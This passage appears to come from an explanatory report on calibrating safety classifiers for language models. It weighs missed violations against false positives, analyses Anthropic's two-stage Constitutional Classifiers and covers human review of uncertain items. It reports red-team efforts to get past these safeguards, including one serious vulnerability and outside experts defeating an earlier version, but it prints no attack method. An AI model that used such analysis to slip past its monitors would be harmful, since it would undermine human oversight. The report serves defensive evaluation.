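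Harsh and colleagues consider the extra detections worth the extra false positives. In their test set, where most prompts are unsafe, each extra violation caught brings about 0.9 extra false positives, which is a good trade. If only one request in a thousand were a violation, the same change would add about 1,050 false positives for each extra violation caught. It would then be worthwhile only if λ were above about 1,050, or if a flag led to something much milder than a refusal.

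The benchmark is also a poor test of the catastrophic case because the researchers removed prompts about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime. It covers violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. A miss is probably far worse than a false positive for a weapons request, but that is much harder to argue for profanity. An automated toxicity scorer labelled the collection that supplied all the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones, so some of the errors are only disagreements with that scorer.

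A detector with high overall recall can still miss many serious requests. Qwen Guard had the highest overall recall but caught only 55% of the 154 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, while the next four models in the ranking caught all of them. A company worried about deliberate misuse might reasonably prefer any of those four.

Some researchers build the preference for recall into a combined score. Suleymanov and colleagues report F2, a variant of F1 that counts a miss four times as heavily as a false positive:

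$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}.$$

Scoring detectors by F2 amounts to weighting a miss four times as heavily as a false positive without discussing that choice. On balanced data, a detector that flags everything gets a respectable-looking F2 of 0.83. In the comparison of 18 guard models by Wu and colleagues, those with much higher recall than precision, such as Llama Guard 2, also often misclassified safe content. High recall is a sensible minimum requirement for a dangerous category, but a company still has to compare the false-positive rates of the detectors that meet it.

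### A fixed false-positive budget

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take nearly the opposite approach. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifiers' thresholds so that each flagged 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat, then looked for the design that was hardest to get past. Few of those conversations are likely to be about building weapons, so fixing this rate in effect limits false positives.

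The budget applies to average users. One probe caught nearly as many attacks as a larger classifier when both had a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but it flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did. A company that wants to protect scientists needs a separate budget for their requests.

In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides on those requests using a weighted average of the two scores. Of every million requests, about 55,000 would get the second check and about 500 would be refused, assuming the 0.05% flag rate from the system's silent run.

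The final system flags about a third less production traffic than the older design, which flagged 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. Comparing the final system with the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported for an earlier version in *Constitutional Classifiers* would suggest an 87% reduction, but that figure was the increase in refusals after adding the classifiers, on an earlier model and different traffic. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final system, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system's main advantage is that it needs only about 3.5% of the compute the older design used.

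### Why can two stages lower both kinds of error?

A second check that reviews only the requests flagged by the first can remove flags but not add them, so it reduces misses only if the first check's threshold is changed to flag more requests. The first check can flag more readily because its flags only trigger the second check. The second check can also flag more readily than it could alone, because it sees only a small share of acceptable requests.

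Suppose two different detectors can each run at setting B or C, and their errors are independent. The system refuses a request only if both detectors flag it.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector at B | 95% | 1% |
| C, then B | 94.1% | 0.05% |
| C, then C | 98.0% | 0.25% |

Two detectors at C beat a single detector at B on both error rates. But if they made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing and the pair would still wrongly flag 5% of acceptable requests. Real detectors fall between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than the scores of two separate classifiers, so the probe added more new information. Averaging the two scores can also flag a request when one score is high and the other is slightly too low to flag it alone, which a rule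 that requires both to flag can't do.

The researchers chose the weights for their combined detectors using the same attacks they used to measure performance, so the measured gain may be slightly too large. Equal weights did almost as well for the main combination, which suggests any overestimate is small.

### What can Anthropic's red-team result support?

Anthropic paid people to try to get past the final system. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

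The result is evidence that finding a broadly useful way past the system takes a lot of effort. It doesn't measure the miss rate, because a single harmful answer that got through wouldn't count as a serious vulnerability, and many of the attempts may never have come close to getting a harmful answer.

It also doesn't establish that the final system is more robust than earlier ones. With a count of one, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older design's rate of 0.019. If the two systems were equally robust, a result this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, though, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between the tests.

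A red-team exercise can miss attacks that other people later find. No participant in the paid programme found a method that worked on every question against an earlier two-stage version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort, and the same could happen to the final system.

The 2025 results need similar care because they come from different versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 3,000 hours of red teaming produced no method that worked on all the target questions, but they were testing a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. The 0.38% comes from a later version, which refused more than 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers.

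### Human review of uncertain items

A company can also send uncertain items to human reviewers. Hu sorted each model's verdicts by confidence, set aside the least confident for review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Error rate, none reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
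| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Handing half of the items to people cut the models' average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%, whereas handing over a random half would have left it at 26%. Review helped OLMo least, because it made many of its errors with high confidence. For all six models, the probabilities they assigned to their verdicts identified errors better than the confidence they stated in words.

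These rates cover only the items that stayed automated. If reviewers were wrong about 10% of the items they received, the overall error rate would be about 13%. Reviewing half of all traffic is also unrealistic for a chatbot, because half a million requests at two minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

When a miss could be catastrophic, the least confident verdicts are the wrong ones to review. A request with a 2% chance of being a violation gets a confident verdict of "safe", but if λ is 1,000 it is well above the threshold for flagging. The cost rule gives a better range. If a perfectly accurate review costs *c*, in units of one false positive, it is cheaper than either automatic decision when

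$$\frac{c}{\lambda} < p < 1-c.$$

With *c* = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, reviewers should see every request whose probability of being a violation is between 0.01% and 90%.

Reviewing flagged requests lowers the total cost of a lenient setting. Setting C flags 50,940 requests per million. If reviewers checked all of them and made no mistakes, the total cost at λ = 1,000 would fall from 59,950 to about 15,100. But only 2% of the flagged requests are violations, so reviewers could stop trusting the flags.

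The benefit disappears quickly if reviewers make mistakes, because every violation they approve is a miss that automatic blocking would have prevented. At λ = 1,000, reviewing C's flags is better than blocking them all only if reviewers miss fewer than 4.5% of the violations they see, even if they never block an acceptable request. At λ = 10,000, they must miss fewer than 0.45%. Annotators in the studies described earlier disagreed with each other far more often than that, although many of their cases were ambiguous. For the most dangerous requests, a company should test its reviewers on known violations before letting them overrule the detector.
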